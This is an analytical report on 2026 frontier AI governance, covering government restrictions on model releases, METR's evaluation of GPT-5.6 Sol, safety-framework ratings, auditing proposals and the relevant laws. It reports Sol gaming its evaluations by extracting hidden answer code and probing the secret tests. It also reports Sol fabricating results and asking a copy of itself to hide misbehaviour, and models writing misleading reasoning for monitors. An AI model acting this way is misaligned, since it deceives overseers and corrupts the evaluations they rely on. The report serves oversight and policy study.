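Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the result as an arbitrary licensing system that worked only after the fact. Transformer suspected that the government was continuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude and was not seriously alarmed by the model. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. The evidence on motive is circumstantial, but such suspicions are hard to dispel when an agency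 does not publish its standard.

Anthropic itself supported a government role, as long as the process was transparent and applied equally to all developers. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers to help the testers. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it also began drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft asks:

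- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could learn of it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score very low on the first question. A scale like this could have given Anthropic and the government something concrete to argue about in June, although a company that helps write the scale has an interest in which cases count as serious.

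### GPT-5.6's first users

The government next became involved in OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release the models only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said this was the best way to work with the administration towards wider access but should not become the "long-term default".

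This differed from the action against Anthropic because OpenAI agreed to the limits before the release. The agreement was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's model off the market. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treated the two cases together as proof that the June order had in practice created a compulsory approval system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion and noted that the administration had reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it.

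Investors and executives also disliked the uncertainty and wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). One startup founder warned that companies might game the tests behind such rules. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published the day OpenAI confirmed the restriction, showed that the behavior of the models themselves could also make test results unreliable.

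### A model METR could not measure

OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual restrictions. METR could read the model's raw reasoning and received a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software. OpenAI also updated its answers to questions METR had asked in an earlier pilot. METR had much better access than it did for o1.

METR could not reliably estimate Sol's abilities because the model cheated too often. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it.

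METR had counted o3's successful cheats as failures. With Sol, the result depended enormously on that choice:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheats as failures may underrate the model, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Discarding them, which seems fairer, left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which matter most for estimating a strong model's time horizon. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is limited evidence of how Sol would behave elsewhere.

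METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence came largely from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing. METR's conclusion also did not settle whether Sol had reached the lower High threshold.

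OpenAI also acknowledged in its system card that Sol had sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, according to R&D World. It told METR about incidents from its own use of the model, including attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

METR found this openness somewhat reassuring because, if OpenAI's monitoring caught these fairly obvious problems, it would probably also catch more dangerous ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This reasoning holds only if a model would not hide dangerous behaviour much better than it hides cheating. METR acknowledged this, writing that it might worry more about a future model that seemed to misbehave less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

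Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or may have recognised them without writing this down. The second explanation is harder to dismiss because METR had observed substantial awareness of the testing environment in its own work.

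Sol's hacking skills were clearer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reported that the security company Irregular found the model had discovered several zero-day flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices, while trying to solve Irregular's test challenges. Finding flaws in real products is stronger evidence of danger than a high score on artificial challenges, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of the same kind of ability.

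OpenAI had to approve METR's text on the same terms as for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR again left its conclusions and tone unchanged. METR also published its uncertainty, which is useful evidence that it did not simply repeat OpenAI's view. There is no public evidence that METR's or Apollo's findings led to the restricted release, which OpenAI attributed to the government.

### Doubts about unreleased models

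OpenAI set its own limits on Astra, its first Critical model. It slowed the release in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI then planned a broad release that would at first reserve the model's strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. Anthropic took a similar approach with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, giving the public and a vetted group different versions.

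Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were using the unreleased Model 2 heavily for programming and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory models it trains but does not intend to sell, so the lack of a release was not in itself a safety decision.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said that by November many staff no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in some tests. Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

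The sources said that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, can teach it to cheat when cheating earns a higher reward. They also said that the most advanced models were showing less of their reasoning, or writing misleading reasoning that satisfied the people monitoring them. METR had seen frequent cheating in Sol and had warned that later models might hide it better, so the employees' concerns fit the outside evidence from June.

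The report does not establish how common these views were. Mills did not name the models or say what share of staff had these doubts, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But employees have seen models and test results that outside evaluators have not. Several also felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

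OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to a recent model whose initial training it had delayed to improve security. Its spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack. Restricting a release reduces misuse by the public, but it protects much less against a model that misbehaves while the company's own staff are using it.

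## Outside testing compared across companies, and the rules that now call for it

Outside testers have had different amounts of time to study models before release. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5 and three weeks with GPT-5, while Google did not disclose how long testers had with Gemini 3 Pro. Researchers have compared companies' policies and testing arrangements on common scales, and lawmakers now require some outside scrutiny.

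### Scores for the safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gives reasons, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can see what to dispute.

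Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind in between. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
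| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Companies also have the least excuse here, because they can copy other industries in writing down who can overrule whom, whereas measuring the risk from a new kind of AI model may require methods that nobody has developed yet.

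A bank's chief risk officer is supposed to tell the rest of management when the bank is taking too much risk. Stelling and colleagues looked for a similar executive at the AI companies, and the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, presumably for its Responsible Scaling Officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero.

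These scores exaggerate the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's officer decides on releases together with the chief executive, and someone who helps make a decision is not well placed to challenge it. OpenAI has no such officer, but SAG reviews the risks of each release, although its members are appointed by the leadership they advise. Google's framework describes its decision-makers in too little detail to show whether anyone has the job of objecting.

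All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. This makes outside testing less useful, because testers often have no clear limit to compare their results against.

The ratings cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that the scoring involved subjective judgment. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy and the April version of Google's framework.

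### What testers can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a company can give a tester: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three levels, each including everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
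|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, including from versions that do not refuse; switch safety filters on and off | System prompt, topics covered in training, details of the safeguards, the company's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| Partial internals | Retrain the model on the tester's own data; see the probability it gives each possible next word; see how filters respond | How the company ran its tests; settings for tools and for generating text | At least 20 business days |
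| Full internals and documents | Read and change the signals inside the model; retrain it towards any objective; inspect the filters directly | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

A tester who can only send queries has to guess which prompts will bring out a dangerous ability. If none do, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may not have found the right prompt. Retraining the model can draw out abilities that prompts miss, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. METR was unable to set such a limit for o1-preview.

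Seeing the model's probabilities also makes rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a certain short, dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has a 99% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^100 is about 0.99). A tester who can read the probabilities can calculate the rate directly.

Testers with full access could look inside a model for signs that it is lying or deliberately underperforming. Researchers have found this useful with open models, but no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model by January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues.

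Most outside tests of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models were close to the queries-only level or below it. METR, for example, had three weeks with GPT-5, which is less than 20 business days. The UK AI Security Institute had somewhat deeper access when it tested GPT-5's safeguards, because it could read the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitors.

Companies have reasons to limit testers' access. A tester can use a model's probabilities to work out details of its size and design, and could misuse a version that never refuses. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and giving testers temporary accounts with limited permissions. They consider partial access to internals "clearly within reach", which seems right, since OpenAI has previously let outsiders retrain some of its models and see their probabilities.

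### How long testers need

In one to three weeks, testers can run existing tests, try ordinary prompts and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, build software suited to the model or repeat runs that failed. These limits matter because a model can fail for trivial reasons, as o1 did in METR's tests.

Testers who get 20 business days or more have time to do this work and to repeat tests often enough for reliable statistics, but few get that long. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

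The figure of 20 business days comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock and colleagues say in one place that the code considers at least this long appropriate for most evaluations, and in another that the code requires it. Either way, the figure gives readers something more specific to check than a promise of "adequate time". Testing for that long can still miss problems, since GPT-4's testers noticed some of its concerning abilities only after two months.

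Besides delaying release, a longer test may produce findings about a version that differs from the released one, because the developer may keep changing the model during those four weeks. Anthropic pointed to such a difference when it responded to Apollo's advice against deploying Opus 4. A company could avoid much of this problem by giving testers a nearly finished model for most of the period and letting them repeat the most important tests on the final version.

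### From testing a model to auditing a company

Even deep access to a model reveals little about how its developer protects the weights, uses the model internally or decides on a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors examine the whole company. Auditors would check the company's claims against confidential evidence, and its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards.

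Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, auditors use more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. The researchers recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

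METR's evaluation of GPT-5 illustrates the difference between access and assurance. Its conclusion depended partly on answers from OpenAI that METR could not verify. Another week with the model would have improved METR's measurements, but to check those answers, METR would have needed documents, interviews or access to OpenAI's systems.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for instance after a company changes a model or its safeguards. To protect auditors' independence, they recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited. They suggest standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Another body would oversee the auditors, much as an American regulator oversees accounting firms.

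The paper has more than 40 authors, several of them from METR and Apollo, which would probably gain influence if companies adopted these ideas. But the paper also calls for standards that current outside assessments, including METR's and Apollo's, mostly don't meet.

### METR's pilot with four companies

In a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed companies instead of individual releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop.

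Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the model's raw reasoning. The companies also filled in a detailed questionnaire about what their models could do, how their staff used AI and how they monitored it. METR then wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies had approved which confidential information it could disclose, one public report covering all four.

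The companies had no right to approve the public report, though METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. These terms were better than those METR had for GPT-5, but its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that June showed that they were not yet normal.

The companies kept two important protections:

- They could remove or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a specific notice.
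- Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could leave the pilot silently, for any reason. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company joined and then withdrew.

METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and objected to removals only when it thought they mattered a lot. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety.

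Leaving out a weak claim is normal editing, but avoiding comparisons between the companies is a greater loss, because few outsiders have ever had confidential information from four competing developers at once. A government or customer deciding which company to trust would have wanted to know which one managed its agents best. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to follow clearer disclosure standards. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

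### Assessors who work inside the companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators in the companies' offices and giving them about the same access as employees who assess similar risks. The evaluators could test live systems, interview staff, attend meetings and read incident reports. A company that refused a request would have to give a reason.

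Other industries already work this way. At least two government inspectors are based at every American nuclear power plant, and federal inspectors must be present when slaughterhouses process animals for human food. Bank supervisors are permanently based at the largest American banks.

METR had already worked inside Anthropic when it went into OpenAI with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The on-site work was planned for two days but took six. The evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 and were often unreliable. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

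Charnock and colleagues reasonably conclude that evaluators should be inside a company before something goes wrong. They recommend a continuous presence, with shorter visits as a temporary substitute. The evaluators would examine at least how the company monitors and restricts its internal agents and whether its models are aligned. The main drawback is that evaluators may grow too close to the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the evaluators, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

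The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and control their text. A company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely embarrassed it. It would have to publish which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected others. One senior employee would be responsible for the response, and the evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

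Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting such a team permanently, with desks, company laptops and continuing access. Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. Under Amodei's proposed terms, a company could still remove commercially sensitive information. That category is broad at an AI company and could cover much of what Anthropic removed from METR's findings that autumn.

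The proposal is mainly about how companies use AI internally. Charnock and colleagues exclude pre-release tests of a finished model because those usually need only ordinary access to the model. Evaluators who had followed a model through training could still warn a board well before launch, but they could not stop the launch themselves. OpenAI's board, for example, can reverse a release decision, but it would have to agree with the evaluators and choose to act.

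### What the rules require

Two laws, a European code and a voluntary agreement now call for outside assessment or for disclosure about it.

| Rule | What it requires | Timing | Can an outsider's negative finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluation of models, with exceptions | The underlying legal duties began in August 2025 | Not by itself, but regulators can act on it |
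| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and disclosure of outside evaluators' role | In force since January 2026 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of compliance | Signed in July 2026 | No |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor | Companies to hire one by 31 December 2026 | No |

The Code of Practice has the most demanding rules on testing individual models. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Charnock and colleagues quote it as requiring signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

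The Code allows two exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluators. A company doesn't need them for a risk if its model is no more dangerous in that respect than one that has already been through the process. It is also excused if it searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The exception for comparable models avoids needless repetition, but a mistake about the earlier model would carry over to the new one, as it would in Anthropic's case for Opus 4.8.

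Under the Code, evaluators supply evidence and the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the company decides it is unacceptable, it must not release the model as it stands. A bad evaluation result therefore has consequences only if the company agrees with it or the European Commission steps in. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine it for refusing.

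California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models used only inside the company. When they release a new frontier model, they must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. Companies can be fined up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Vague wording such as "where appropriate" makes a violation harder to prove, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

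Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The legislature had passed it with broad support (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The law requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety framework requirements.

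Such an audit could reveal that a company had ignored its own policy, which disclosure alone might never show. But an auditor who checks compliance does not have to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, and a company could probably pass by carefully following a weak policy. A yearly audit could also easily find a problem only after several more models had been released. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 between February and September 2026.

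The White House Accord of September 2026 creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to internal safety controls, outside auditors and supervision by their boards. In December they settled on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

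| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described several layers of review, with each company's directors independently reviewing the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A critical report would therefore reach people with the power to stop a release, which neither California nor Illinois guarantees, though the accord does not oblige them to use that power.

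As Stan points out, the companies have a deadline for hiring auditors, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then release several models before its directors receive an audit report.
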